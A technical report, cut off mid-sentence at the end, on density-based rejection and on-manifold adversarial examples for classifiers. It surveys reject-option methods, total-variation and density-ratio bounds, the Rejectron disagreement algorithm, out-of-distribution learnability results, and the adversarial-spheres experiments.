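# On-manifold adversarial examples and the limits of density-based rejection

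## The idea of rejecting unfamiliar inputs

Density-based rejection is a safety measure for classifiers, the machine-learning programs that sort inputs such as photographs into categories. An engineer fits a separate statistical model that scores how closely an input resembles the training data. If a new input resembles it too little, the system returns no label. Researchers have proposed the measure as a guard against faulty sensors and other sources of odd inputs, and as a defence against people who deliberately search for a classifier's mistakes. How much protection it gives depends on whether harmful inputs look unlike the training data and whether the score reflects the difference.

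Let P be the training distribution, which produces both the training inputs and the ordinary inputs that arrive once the classifier is in use. Let the error set E contain every input the classifier gets wrong, and let μ(E) be the probability that an input drawn from P is in E. A classifier with 99 percent accuracy on fresh test inputs has a μ(E) of about 0.01. An adversary doesn't have to draw from P and can use any distribution Q, including one that puts all its weight on a single carefully chosen input.

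### Adversarial examples and the reject option

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has crafted so that a classifier mislabels it while a human sees nothing wrong. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods*, illustrate this with two pictures of a bagel that look the same to the eye, one of which a neural network labels a piano. The usual recipe starts from a correctly classified input x₀ with true label y₀ and searches for a small change δ that makes the classifier's loss L (the quantity that training pushes down) as large as possible:

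$$x^* = x_0 + \delta, \qquad \delta = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(x_0 + \delta,\, y_0)$$

The constraint limits the change in each pixel value to at most ε. This keeps the true label the same, since a photograph of a bagel with a little added noise still shows a bagel. An attacker who has the classifier's parameters can follow the gradient of the loss step by step. In tests by Li and colleagues, this reduced a network's accuracy from 93.34 to 0.01 percent on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as dogs and trucks. No pixel value changed by more than 3 percent of the full range. Models other than neural networks are vulnerable too. The accuracy of a plain logistic regression that tells handwritten zeros from ones fell from 99.95 to 72.96 percent.

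A classifier with a reject option, also called abstention, can decline to label an input. Formally, a classifier h becomes a model m that returns either h(x) or a rejection symbol ∅, and a second function, the rejector, decides which. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) traces the study of these models to 1970 and distinguishes two reasons for rejecting. Ambiguity rejection covers regions where the model can't recover the correct relation between input and label, for instance because two classes overlap. Novelty rejection covers inputs too dissimilar to anything in the training set. The survey lists adversarial examples under novelty, alongside broken sensors and drift, among the reasons a test input may differ from the training data. This classification assumes that adversarial examples are novel, which is disputed.

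A model that rejects every input makes no mistakes but is useless, so any claim about a rejector has to include its false rejection rate α, the share of ordinary inputs from P that it rejects.

### How the density rule works

The rule goes back to Bishop (1994), in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*. Companies hesitated to use neural networks because nobody could show that a trained network would stay reliable in routine operation, and Bishop identified novel inputs as an important source of errors. He gave a quantitative procedure for assessing novelty, studied how novelty related to the reliability of the network's outputs, and demonstrated the procedure on the monitoring of oil flow in pipelines. Roberts and Tarassenko (1994) used a similar idea in *A Probabilistic Resource Allocating Network for Novelty Detection*. They modelled the "normal" states of a system as a mixture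 of bell curves, set a novelty threshold, and used the resulting model to detect epileptic seizures in medical recordings.

In its modern form, as Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, state it with credit to Bishop, the rule has three steps. Fit a density model p̂ to the training inputs, ignoring their labels. Choose a threshold τ. Refuse to classify any x for which p̂(x) falls below τ. The threshold follows from the share of ordinary inputs that the operator is willing to lose:

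$$\Pr_{x \sim P}\big[\hat p(x) < \tau\big] = \alpha$$

The likelihood of x under the model is p̂(x), and papers usually give its logarithm. The likelihood is a density, not a probability, so it can be well above 1, as it is at the peak of a narrow enough bell curve. Integrating the density over a region gives a probability, but a single point has no volume, so its probability is zero.

One can also estimate the region directly, without estimating the density. *Support vector method for novelty detection* (2000) finds a "simple" subset of input space such that a draw from the underlying distribution falls outside it with a probability fixed in advance, which is equivalent to α.

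Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*, turned the threshold into a statistical test. They fitted a PixelCNN, a network that predicts an image pixel by pixel and so yields a likelihood for the whole, and then ranked each new image among the N training images. If T of those have a likelihood no higher than the new image's, its p-value is

$$p = \frac{T+1}{N+1}$$

With the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and α at 5 percent, an image is rejected when fewer than 2,500 training images score as low as it does or lower. Strictly, the comparison images should be as new to the model as the input is, but the model was trained on these. This seems to have made little difference, since Song and colleagues found that p-values for clean test images were almost uniform, as they should be.

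Getting α right is easy, but it doesn't show that the rule catches adversarial inputs, because the calibration uses only ordinary ones. A random score that ignored the image could also be thresholded to reject 5 percent of ordinary inputs, and it would reject 5 percent of the adversary's inputs too. The fraction of adversarial inputs that the rule rejects depends on where Q lies and how p̂ behaves there, which no amount of testing on draws from P can determine.

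### The manifold hypothesis

Adversarial examples differ from ordinary images by an invisible amount, but the manifold hypothesis gives a reason to expect them to have low density. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers, and nearly every way of filling in those numbers gives static. The hypothesis holds that natural inputs lie on or near a surface of much lower dimension, called the data manifold, inside this 3,072-dimensional space. Moving along the surface changes a picture into another plausible picture, while a step in almost any other direction leaves the surface.

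Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, use this to explain why adversarial examples tend to lie off the manifold. The classifier's decision boundaries extend through the whole input space, including regions where it had no training data. An image may be far from every boundary along the manifold but close to one in a direction that leads off it. A small distortion will probably move the image off the manifold anyway, so an attacker who simply follows the gradient ends up with an off-manifold adversarial example. If attacks work this way, a detector only has to check whether the input is off the manifold, and needs no knowledge of the attack.

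Several groups built on this reasoning. Li and colleagues describe it as the main assumption behind detection methods in general, and *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks by Leveraging an Entire GAN* (2018) cites three 2017 papers that argue for it. The hypothesis in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (2017) is that an adversarial input leaves the manifold of its correct class and moves "towards (but not onto)" that of the wrong one. The paper estimates density from distances to training examples in the classifier's last hidden layer.

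Song and colleagues made the strongest form of the claim, that adversarial examples lie mainly in low-probability regions of the training distribution and fool classifiers mainly for that reason. They showed that adversarial changes of about 3 percent per pixel systematically lowered the likelihood that their PixelCNN assigned to CIFAR-10 images. But random noise of the same size also lowered the likelihood, and it did not hurt the classifier's accuracy in the same way, so low density can't fully explain why adversarial examples work. It might still be a good way to detect them, as long as attackers keep producing low-density inputs.

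Adversarial perturbations might stay on the data manifold. Malinin and Gales hold that no one can rule these out, because a model can't do better than its own error rate and ambiguity in the data puts a lower limit on that rate. Their argument doesn't separate two cases. In the first, the input is an image of a different class that happens to lie close to the original, and the classifier may be right to change its answer. In the second, which is what this report means by an on-manifold adversarial example, the input is deliberately found, misclassified, and on the data manifold, and it keeps its true label. Errors on unambiguous images guarantee that such inputs exist, but ambiguity alone does not. The classifier that Song and colleagues attacked still got 8 percent of its test images wrong.

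### What "on-manifold" can mean

The term covers three different properties, and arguments about density-based rejection often go wrong by sliding between them.

An input can lie in the support of P, meaning roughly that P gives nonzero probability to every neighbourhood of it, however small. It can have ordinary density under P, meaning that a perfect density model would place it above the threshold τ. Or it can be a draw from P, meaning that it was produced by the same process as the training data, without anyone choosing it.

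A point can be in a distribution's support and still have very low density. The support of the standard normal distribution is the entire number line, so it includes x = 5. But the density at 5 is about 0.0000015, compared with 0.4 at the centre, and only about one draw in 1.7 million lands at least that far from 0. A density rule with α at 5 percent rejects everything beyond 1.96 in either direction, where the density is below 0.058, so it rejects x = 5. A proof that errors exist somewhere in the support is therefore no argument against rejecting by density, because the errors could all be at points the rule rejects.

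Now take x = 1, where the density is 0.24. The rule rightly accepts this input because it is not unusual. Suppose a classifier on this line is correct everywhere except between 0.999 and 1.001. Then μ(E) is about 0.0005, or one mistake in two thousand draws, and most people would call the classifier excellent. An adversary who finds this interval can submit x = 1 every time and always succeed. Each submission has ordinary density, but the submissions are not drawn from P, so the error rate on P does not predict how often they succeed.

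The manifold that Malinin and Gales describe contains all natural images, whichever dataset they come from. A photograph from another dataset is therefore on the manifold, but it is out-of-distribution (OOD) for a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, meaning that it comes from a distribution other than P. This is true even if nobody intended any harm. Being on the manifold therefore doesn't imply that such a photograph has ordinary density under P, or even that it lies in the support of P.

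### Unfamiliar inputs and uncertain labels

Density-based rejection depends on the input and not on its label. Confidence-based rejection instead rejects an input when the classifier has low confidence in its label, even if the input looks ordinary. *Rejection via Learning Density Ratios* (2024) describes the common version, in which the model abstains whenever the classifier's confidence score is below a threshold.

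If a classifier of handwritten digits is given a photograph of a shoe, the density rule should reject it because nothing like it occurred in training, even if the classifier labels it a 7 with near certainty. The confidence rule should reject a hasty scrawl halfway between a 4 and a 9. People often write such digits, so the scrawl's density may be ordinary, but the classifier's probabilities will be split between the two. Malinin and Gales give a threshold rule based on entropy, which measures how evenly the probabilities are spread. The entropy is 0.69 for a scrawl at 50 percent each and 0.06 for a digit at 99 to 1, so any threshold between those values rejects the scrawl and keeps the clear digit.

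Hendrickx and colleagues call a rejector separated if it filters inputs before they reach the classifier and shares no information with it, and dependent if it uses the classifier's output. A density model fitted to raw inputs is separated, so it can be added to any existing classifier but cannot account for where that classifier goes wrong. A confidence rule is dependent and can partly account for this, but it also inherits the classifier's faults. Song and colleagues chose density for that reason, arguing that an attacker could exploit a misspecified classifier to corrupt its uncertainty estimates along with its labels. Some scores use both kinds of information. The trust score in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier* (2018) first discards the share α of each class's training examples with the lowest density. It then compares an input's distance to the remaining examples of the predicted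 class with its distance to the nearest other class.

In the bell-curve example, the density rule cannot catch the error at x = 1. A confidence rule would catch it only if the classifier were unsure in that narrow gap, so a limit on density-based rejection doesn't necessarily apply to abstention in general. Either rule still makes the attacker's task harder because, as Malinin and Gales point out, an attack on a system with a detector must both change the prediction and escape detection.

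### Two ways for a density rule to fail

A harmful input can get past a density rule because it really is ordinary, as with x = 1. A better density model wouldn't reject x = 1, because the true density there is also above the threshold.

The rule can also fail when the fitted model scores an unfamiliar input as ordinary. Suppose the curve fitted to the bell-shaped data has a spurious second bump at x = 5. The rule would then accept 5, which P almost never produces. Tests on ordinary inputs would be unlikely to reveal the bump, because those inputs almost never fall there. *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks by Leveraging an Entire GAN* uses a trained discriminator network to measure likeness, and states that its defense requires adversarial inputs to be unlikely to fall in places off the manifold where the discriminator's score is high. Real density models can make a similar error. Nalisnick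 and colleagues found that models fitted to CIFAR-10 gave higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. A better model, or a better score computed from the same model, could in principle fix this kind of failure.

Different evidence bears on each failure. To study whether harmful inputs can be truly ordinary, researchers can prove what any rejector could achieve when Q overlaps with P. They can also experiment on artificial data whose density is known exactly, so that the results don't depend on the quality of a fitted model, or search for misclassified images while staying on an approximation of the image manifold. To test whether models score unfamiliar inputs as ordinary, researchers can fit a model to one set of images, show it a different set, and compare the likelihoods.

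Tests of a complete detector against an attacker are harder to interpret. They measure how often the defence holds, which matters most to users. But nobody knows the true density of natural photographs, so when an adversarial image gets past the detector, we can't tell from the test alone whether the image really had high density or the model overestimated its density.

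## Proofs: what rejection can achieve when bad inputs overlap the training data

Any rejection rule, whatever score it uses, rejects some set R of inputs. Its false rejection rate α is P(R), and it rejects the adversary's input with probability Q(R). If P and Q are nearly the same distribution, no rule can make Q(R) large while keeping P(R) small. Two inequalities quantify this limit.

### How much of Q any rule can reject

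The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to the same set of inputs:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \sup_A \,|Q(A) - P(A)|$$

Since R is one of the sets A, it follows at once that

$$Q(R) \le \alpha + \mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$$

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) prove this more intuitively in *Beyond Perturbations*. One can produce a draw from Q by taking a draw from P and changing it with probability TV(P, Q). If the rule rejects the result, either it would have rejected the original draw too, or the draw was changed. When P and Q are identical, the rule rejects the same share α of both. When they don't overlap at all, TV(P, Q) is 1 and the inequality sets no limit.

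The other inequality compares densities. Suppose that Q's density q is nowhere more than B times P's density p. Then

$$Q(R) = \int_R q(x)\,dx \;\le\; B\int_R p(x)\,dx = B\alpha$$

This also holds on part of the input space. If q is at most B times p on some region, then the rejected inputs in that region make up at most Bα of Q.

Goldwasser and colleagues use mushrooms to show how far apart the two limits can be. A classifier learns from pictures of 100 species in equal numbers, and its users then send pictures of ten species, also in equal numbers, nine known and one new. The total variation distance is 0.91, so the first inequality would let a rule reject over 90 percent of the users' pictures. But each known species is only ten times as common among those pictures as in training, so if α is 0.1 percent, the rule can reject pictures of known species amounting to at most 1 percent of Q.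 It can also reject all pictures of the new species, the remaining 10 percent of Q, without rejecting any more of P, because P never produces them.

Neither inequality depends on how the rule works or how much data went into it. Both hold even for a detector that knows P and Q exactly.

### An adversary who collects ordinary mistakes

Imagine an adversary who takes ordinary inputs, runs them through the classifier, and submits only those it gets wrong. Then Q is P restricted to the error set E. Its density is p(x)/μ(E) inside E and zero elsewhere, so B = 1/μ(E), and

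$$Q(R) = \frac{P(R \cap E)}{\mu(E)} \le \frac{\alpha}{\mu(E)}$$

A rule that rejects every error therefore needs an α of at least μ(E).

Suppose a classifier has μ(E) of 1 percent and its operator accepts an α of 0.5 percent. Out of 10,000 ordinary inputs, the classifier gets about 100 wrong and the rule may reject 50. The best possible rule rejects only errors, so it catches half of them. A rule statistically independent of E catches only 0.5 percent of the errors, because its 50 rejections include half an error on average. The total variation inequality is almost useless here, because the distance between P and Q is 0.99 and the resulting upper bound on the share caught is 99.5 percent.

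Most real rules fall between these two cases, and a rearrangement of the formula shows what determines where:

$$Q(R) = \alpha \cdot \frac{P(E \mid R)}{\mu(E)}$$

The fraction is the classifier's error rate on the rejected inputs divided by its error rate overall. If the lowest-density 0.5 percent of inputs have an error rate of 10 percent, ten times the average, a density rule that rejects them catches 5 percent of the errors. If the classifier makes all its mistakes on high-density inputs, the same rule catches none, which is worse than rejecting at random.

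At the settings people use in practice, the limit α/μ(E) is often not the main obstacle. When α is 5 percent and μ(E) is 1 percent, the limit exceeds 1, so the operator could reject every error without using all of α. For the CIFAR-10 classifier in *PixelDefend*, which misclassified 8 percent of its test images, an α of 5 percent could cover at most 62.5 percent of the mistakes. In both cases a density rule is likely to fall well short of the limit, because it has no information about where the mistakes are.

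### An adversary who needs only one input

Neither inequality constrains an adversary who puts all of Q on a single point. If P has a density, any single point has probability zero under P, so the total variation distance is 1 and no finite B exists. Q(R) is 1 if the rule rejects the point and 0 if it accepts it. The adversary succeeds if they can find even one error that the rule accepts, even when the rule catches half the errors on average.

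Covering every error doesn't have to be expensive. Recall the classifier on the bell curve that is wrong only between 0.999 and 1.001. A rule that rejects exactly this interval stops every attack and costs about 0.05 percent of ordinary inputs. A density rule can also stop every attack, but it must raise its threshold until it rejects everything farther than 0.999 from the centre. This costs about 32 percent of ordinary inputs, more than 600 times as much. In general, a density rule that rejects all of E needs

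$$\alpha \;\ge\; \Pr_{x\sim P}\Big[\,p(x) < \sup_{x' \in E} p(x')\Big]$$

so the cost depends on the densest mistake, however rare that mistake is.

The common view that rejection works only if adversarial inputs look unlike the training data is therefore right for a rule that uses only density. Such a rule must treat two inputs of equal density the same way, even if the classifier is right about one and wrong about the other. A rule based on where the classifier errs could reject E, however ordinary its members look, with a rejection rate of μ(E).

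Confidence-based rejection tries to identify the classifier's errors from its own output. It reaches the limit if every wrong answer has lower confidence than every right one, because the least confident μ(E) share of inputs is then exactly the error set. Malinin and Gales expect on-manifold adversarial examples to lie near the decision boundaries between classes, where confidence is usually lower. If they are right, a confidence rule should catch many errors that a density rule misses. But a classifier's answer can change abruptly at a boundary, with confidence near 1 on both sides, and the one-point adversary needs only one confident mistake.

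We also can't assume that the rejector knows E. With two classes, a rejector that knew the classifier was wrong about an input would also know the right label, and could correct the answer instead of withholding it. A practical rule must therefore reject a somewhat larger set that contains E, can be found without knowing the labels, and still has low probability under P.

### Rejecting where plausible classifiers disagree

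One option is to reject every input on which classifiers that fit the training data disagree. Suppose a machine works within some unbroken range of temperatures, but nobody knows the limits. In the training data, it worked from 20 to 30 degrees and failed at 19 and below and at 32 and above. Every range that fits these data includes 20 to 30 and excludes 19 and 32, so the ranges differ only between 19 and 20 and between 30 and 32. Rejecting inputs in those two gaps leaves no errors, whatever an adversary submits. Ordinary inputs rarely fall in the gaps, because otherwise the training data would probably have included some.

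This rule does not use density. It accepts a temperature of 500 degrees, which may never occur under P, and correctly predicts failure. It rejects 31 degrees, which is only one degree from a training example.

The set of disagreements can also be enormous. If the machine failed in every training example, it could still work in a narrow range between any two neighbouring temperatures, so rejecting every possible disagreement would mean rejecting almost every input. Goldwasser and colleagues cite Kivinen's 1990 result that a learner that must never make a mistake and can abstain only rarely needs an exponential number of examples even to learn rectangles, with training and test inputs both drawn from a uniform distribution.

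Their solution is to give the learner a batch of unlabelled test inputs before it decides what to reject. In the all-failures case, it rejects any gap between training examples that contains more than k test inputs, and predicts failure everywhere else. The true working range must fit inside a single gap between training examples, so the learner makes at most k mistakes on the batch.

The general algorithm, Rejectron, first fits a classifier h to the training data. It then searches for another classifier c that matches h on every training input but differs from it on as many inputs in the test batch as possible. If the two differ on more than a fraction ε of the batch, Rejectron rejects every input on which they differ, including future ones, and searches again using the test inputs that remain. It stops when it finds no c that differs from h on more than that fraction. Each round of rejections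 removes more than ε of the batch, so there are at most 1/ε rounds.

Few errors remain when Rejectron stops, because the correct labelling f is itself one of the classifiers that agree with h on the training data. If h were still wrong on more than ε of the batch, Rejectron could choose f as its next c, so it would not have stopped. Rejectron is also unlikely to reject many ordinary inputs. The rejected region contains no training examples, and a few classifiers from a limited class define its shape. A region like that would probably contain a training example if it had much probability under P.

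The theorem makes several assumptions. There are two labels, and the correct label of an input doesn't change between training and use. The correct labelling belongs to a class C of classifiers that is known in advance. C has VC dimension d, meaning that d is the largest number of points that classifiers in C can label in every possible way (2 for intervals on a line). The learner gets n labelled inputs from P and n unlabelled ones from Q, and has a procedure that finds the classifier in C with the fewest errors on any labelled dataset. Nothing is assumed about how P and Q are related. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, Rejectron rejects at most ε* of P and makes accepted mistakes on at most 2ε* of Q, where

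$$\epsilon^* = \sqrt{\frac{8d\ln 2n}{n}} + \frac{8\ln(16/\delta)}{n}$$

With a VC dimension d of 10, a million examples of each kind, and δ at 1 percent, ε* is 3.4 percent. If d is as large as n, ε* exceeds 1 and the theorem guarantees nothing. The theorem therefore probably gives no guarantee for most deep image classifiers, which tend to have far more adjustable parameters than training images.

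### Rare regions and repeated mistakes

The theorem applies even when Q is P restricted to a rare region, which is the case that defeats a density rule. A companion theorem lets the adversary choose the test batch after inspecting h, so the batch can consist entirely of ordinary inputs that h gets wrong. Then f disagrees with h on the whole batch while agreeing with it on all the training data, so Rejectron must keep rejecting until at most a share ε of the batch is left. This is consistent with the limit α/μ(E), because a classifier from C that fits the training data perfectly has a μ(E) of roughly d/n, much smaller than the allowed false rejection rate of roughly √(d/n).

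The batch helps because it shows what the adversary is targeting. Each input may look ordinary, but many inputs concentrated in a region where the labels are uncertain are suspicious. To test this, Goldwasser and colleagues trained classifiers on 56,000 images of eight handwritten lowercase letters. They took one misclassified example of each letter and made 3,000 near-copies of it, changing a single pixel by at most 4 brightness levels out of 256. They mixed these with an equal number of ordinary letters.

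SelectiveNet, a neural network trained to abstain, rejected 24 percent of the mixture, only slightly more than the 21 percent of ordinary letters it had rejected, and the paper reports that it made errors on the repeated letters. It did well on an easier test, rejecting 46 percent of a set in which half the letters were capitals. A simplified version of the disagreement method, which trains a second classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs, had low error and rejection rates on the attack. But thousands of copies of eight images are unusually easy to recognise as a group, so an adversary who used a different misclassified image each time would be a harder test.

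The guarantee also concerns the share of the batch that the classifier gets wrong, so it is useful against a spammer who wants thousands of images to get through but offers little against an adversary who needs to succeed once. With the same d, n and δ as before, the companion theorem limits accepted mistakes to about 2 percent of the batch, or 20,000 inputs out of a million. The method also needs the batch in advance, or at least a chance to act later. For example, Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a site could run its offensive-image detector daily and flag the rejected images for inspection.

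### Why the square root is unavoidable

When P and Q are the same, learners can reduce the error to roughly d/n. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some classes, no learner can keep the sum of rejections on P and errors on Q below a constant times √(d/n). Their proof also uses a rare region of P.

In the construction with d = 2 and n = 10,000, P is uniform over the numbers from 1 to 80,000, and Q is uniform over the first 400. The correct label is 1 for two unknown numbers among those 400 and 0 for everything else. On average, the training data include only about 47 of the 400. The learner could reject the roughly 353 unseen numbers, which make up about 0.44 percent of P. Or it could label them all 0 and misclassify any unseen 1s, which on average make up about 0.44 percent of Q. More unlabelled draws from Q wouldn't help, since the learner still couldn't tell which two numbers are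 labelled 1.

The density-ratio inequality also shows this trade-off. If a learner knew P and Q, it could reject every input whose density under Q is more than 1/ε times its density under P. These inputs make up less than ε of P. On the remaining inputs, the density under Q is at most 1/ε times the density under P, so accepted errors make up at most μ(E)/ε of Q. If μ(E) is 1 percent and ε is 10 percent, the learner rejects at most 10 percent of P and accepts errors on at most 10 percent of Q. Lowering ε reduces the limit on rejections but raises the limit on errors, and the two limits are equal when ε is the square root of μ(E).

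In general, though, a learner can't estimate this ratio well enough from examples. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that if there are N possible inputs, even telling identical distributions from completely disjoint ones takes on the order of √N examples. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values with 256 levels each, so N is 256 to the power 3,072. Rejectron avoids this problem by looking only for differences on which classifiers in C disagree.

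### When no classifier fits perfectly

The guarantee depends heavily on the assumption that some classifier in C is always right. Goldwasser and colleagues also consider a class whose best member has an error rate of up to η on both the training and the test distribution. They show that the sum of rejections and errors then can't be guaranteed to fall below √(η/8), even with unlimited data. In their construction with η at 2 percent, ten rare inputs each have probability 1 percent under P, and all of them have label 0 in training. Q consists only of these ten, and one of them, which the learner can't identify, now has label 1. If the learner rejects all ten, it rejects 10 percent of P, and if it accepts them all as 0, it is wrong on 10 percent of Q. An imperfect fit allows an input's label to change between training and use without the learner being able to detect it.

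*Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) states the trade-off for every rejection rate. Let λ measure how badly the best classifier in the class fits the training and test labels together. At a false rejection rate of α, the error on Q can be on the order of λ/α, and no learner can do better in general, even with unlimited data and computing time. If λ is 1 percent and α is 5 percent, the error can be 20 percent, up to a constant factor. So a model that fits well overall can still be unreliable on a well-chosen Q.

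Other recent work tries to make such learners practical to run. Rejectron has to find the best-fitting classifier, which can take an impractical amount of computation for many classes of classifiers. According to *Learning When to Stop* (2026), a series of papers since 2024 has designed efficient algorithms that make assumptions only about the training distribution and allow any Q. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) fits a polynomial to the training labels, then builds a selector that keeps the error on the accepted part of Q to at most (λ + training error)/α. *Learning When to Stop* extends the approach to imitation learning, where a system copies an expert's actions and can stop when it reaches unfamiliar situations. The λ/α limit still applies to this work when the fit is imperfect.

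### Detectors that never see the adversary's inputs

A density rule is usually set up before a test batch is available. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues asked when a detector trained only on data from P can learn to recognise inputs from another distribution Q. Their extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), gives conditions under which it can and cannot. They call detection learnable if, for every Q under consideration and any share π of test inputs from Q, the detector's error rate approaches the best that its class of rules allows as the training data grow.

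Overlap between P and Q rules this out under mild conditions. Suppose P is uniform between 0 and 2, and Q is uniform between 1 and 3. A detector must decide whether to accept inputs between 1 and 2, where P and Q have the same density. It should accept them if only 1 percent of test inputs come from Q, and reject them if 99 percent do. The training data come only from P and contain no information about π, so the detector cannot learn which choice is better, however much data it has. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) credits Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath with an earlier discussion of the same obstacle.

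Fang and colleagues prove that detection can remain unlearnable even when P and Q have disjoint supports, if the class of rules has finite VC dimension and can accept infinitely many inputs. Garov and Chaudhuri show that the problem remains even if the detector may use any rule and the amount of data it needs may vary from one pair of distributions to another. For every detector, there is a disjoint pair on which its expected error rate is at least π(1 − π), where π is the fraction of inputs that come from Q. This bound is 25 percent when half the inputs come from Q. A finite sample is compatible with infinitely many training distributions, and Q could occupy the spaces between the examples. A detector that rejected those spaces to be safe would also reject much of P.

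Garov and Chaudhuri also prove that density-based rejection works under stronger assumptions. The supports must be disjoint, and P's density must be Hölder continuous with known constants C and γ, which limits how quickly it can change:

$$|p(x) - p(y)| \le C\,\|x-y\|^{\gamma}$$

If the density at x is t, it can't fall to zero within a distance of (t/C)^(1/γ). The supports don't overlap, so no input from Q can lie that close to x. A learner can therefore estimate the density and accept only regions where it is high enough, with an error rate that goes to zero as the amount of data grows. If the support of P also has a known maximum diameter, a fixed amount of data is enough to reach a given error rate for every such P and Q.

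This is probably the best theoretical case for density rules, but it assumes that harmful inputs never come from the same regions as ordinary ones. An on-manifold adversarial example with ordinary density under P violates that assumption.

The negative results don't contradict the theorem for Rejectron, because the tasks are different. Fang and colleagues require a detector to recognise every input from Q, including those that the classifier would label correctly. Goldwasser and colleagues count only mistakes on inputs the learner accepts, and their learner sees unlabelled inputs from Q. If Q equals P and the classifier is accurate, Rejectron can accept almost everything and do well, whereas a detector that must tell P from Q can only guess. Abstention may therefore still prevent errors even when nobody can identify the source of an input.

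### What depends on the adversary and the classifier

The theorems hold for a given Q or for the worst possible one, but they don't predict which Q a system will face. Goldwasser and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Yuan and colleagues of people who post explicit images online and try to evade automatic filters. These people used conspicuous distortions, such as a large coloured rectangle over part of the picture, and the study found that they probably rely on a fixed set of tricks rather than on gradients. A density rule might catch many of those images. It would do much worse against someone who collected a filter's ordinary mistakes, and the proofs don't establish how common such people are.

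The proofs also don't show where a real classifier's errors lie. No theorem gives P(E | R), the error rate among low-density inputs, for a trained neural network, but researchers can measure it on artificial data such as points on two concentric spheres.

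## A distribution known exactly: two concentric spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) built such a dataset in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (first circulated as *Adversarial Spheres*) to study how adversarial examples depend on the geometry of the data. Each input is a list of n numbers, treated as a point in n dimensions. Half the points lie on a sphere of radius 1 around the origin and have label 0, and the other half lie on a sphere of radius R = 1.3 around the origin and have label 1. "Sphere" here means the surface only. They draw each point by generating n independent numbers from a standard normal distribution and rescaling the list to length 1 or 1.3. In the main experiments, n is 500.

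Anyone who knows the rule can classify an input by checking whether its length exceeds 1.15. The dataset is useful because an input's length determines both its true label and whether it lies on the data manifold, which are hard to establish for photographs. An input is on the manifold exactly when its length is 1 or 1.3, and nobody has to judge whether an altered input still shows the same thing.

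### Searching for errors on the sphere

Gilmer and colleagues designed a search that never leaves the sphere. It starts from a random point x and looks for a point x̂ that makes the classifier's loss as large as possible, subject to

$$\|\hat x\|_2 = \|x\|_2$$

The search takes up to 1,000 steps, each of which moves the point along the gradient of the loss and then rescales it to its original length. Rescaling keeps the true label the same, so every error the search finds is an on-manifold adversarial example. The search stops at the first error when estimating how close the errors are, but runs all 1,000 steps when looking for the worst errors and may then end far from where it started. Finding the exact nearest error is NP-hard in general, so no known method does it efficiently, and the true distances may be shorter than those measured.

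The first network had two hidden layers with 1,000 ReLU units (a ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise). It trained on 50 million different points and then classified 20 million fresh ones, 10 million from each sphere, without an error. We can therefore be 95 percent confident that its error rate is below about 1.5 in 10 million. The search still found errors on the inner sphere, where the mean distance from a random point to the nearest error found was 0.18. By comparison, the closest pair among 10,000 random points was 1.25 apart.

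The paper also plots the network's decisions on flat slices through the origin, where the two spheres appear as concentric circles. On a slice in random directions, the boundary runs close to the midpoint between the circles. On a slice through two of the worst errors, the network misclassifies the entire outer circle. In 500 dimensions there are so many other directions that random test points practically never come near such a slice.

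The errors seem to disappear with fewer dimensions. In two dimensions, where the spheres are circles, a network of the same design made no errors after training on only 100 points. For n from 10 to 90, after enough training, searches from 100 starting points found no errors, though this doesn't prove that none exist. At n = 100, the mean distance to an error levelled off at about 0.7.

### Averaging hides wrong coefficients

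A ReLU network is too complicated for anyone to write down its error set. Gilmer and colleagues therefore also trained a "quadratic network", which has one hidden layer of h units, squares each unit's value and adds up the squares:

$$\hat y(x) = w\sum_{j=1}^{h}(W_1x)_j^2 + b$$

The matrix W₁ and the numbers w and b are what the network learns. After a rotation of the coordinates, which turns x into a point z of the same length, and a rescaling, the formula becomes

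$$\hat y(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i z_i^2 - 1$$

A positive value means "outer sphere". The decision boundary is an ellipsoid whose half-axes have lengths 1/√αᵢ. It separates the two spheres perfectly if every half-axis is between 1 and 1.3 long, that is, if every αᵢ is between 1/R² = 0.592 and 1. If any αᵢ exceeds 1, the ellipsoid dips inside the inner sphere along that axis, and the network misclassifies points on the inner sphere near that axis. If any αᵢ is below 0.592, the network makes errors on the outer sphere.

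Random tests are unlikely to reveal a wrong coefficient. On the inner sphere, the squares zᵢ² add up to 1, so the sum in the formula is a weighted average of the coefficients. A random point spreads its weight almost evenly over all 500 axes, and the network labels it correctly as long as the coefficients are right on average. An adversary can shift weight towards the axes with large coefficients.

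Suppose 200 of the 500 coefficients are 1.15, which is too high, and the other 300 are 0.6, which is acceptable. The network makes no errors on the outer sphere. It misclassifies a point on the inner sphere only when the 200 axes with high coefficients account for more than 73 percent of the point's squared length. At a random point they account for 40 percent on average, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, so the probability of an error is below 10⁻²⁵. Yet the distance from a typical point to the nearest error is only about 0.34.

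When Gilmer and colleagues gave the quadratic network a fixed training set of a million points, they got a real case of this kind. The trained network made no errors on 20 million test points, but most of its coefficients were outside the permitted range. The paper gives two versions of the figures. According to its main text, 325 of the 500 coefficients were wrong and the estimated error rate was about 10⁻²⁰. The caption of the histogram gives 394 wrong coefficients and an error rate of 10⁻¹¹. Either way most coefficients were wrong, and the exponents are rough anyway. They come from the central limit theorem, which approximates the error rate on the inner sphere by

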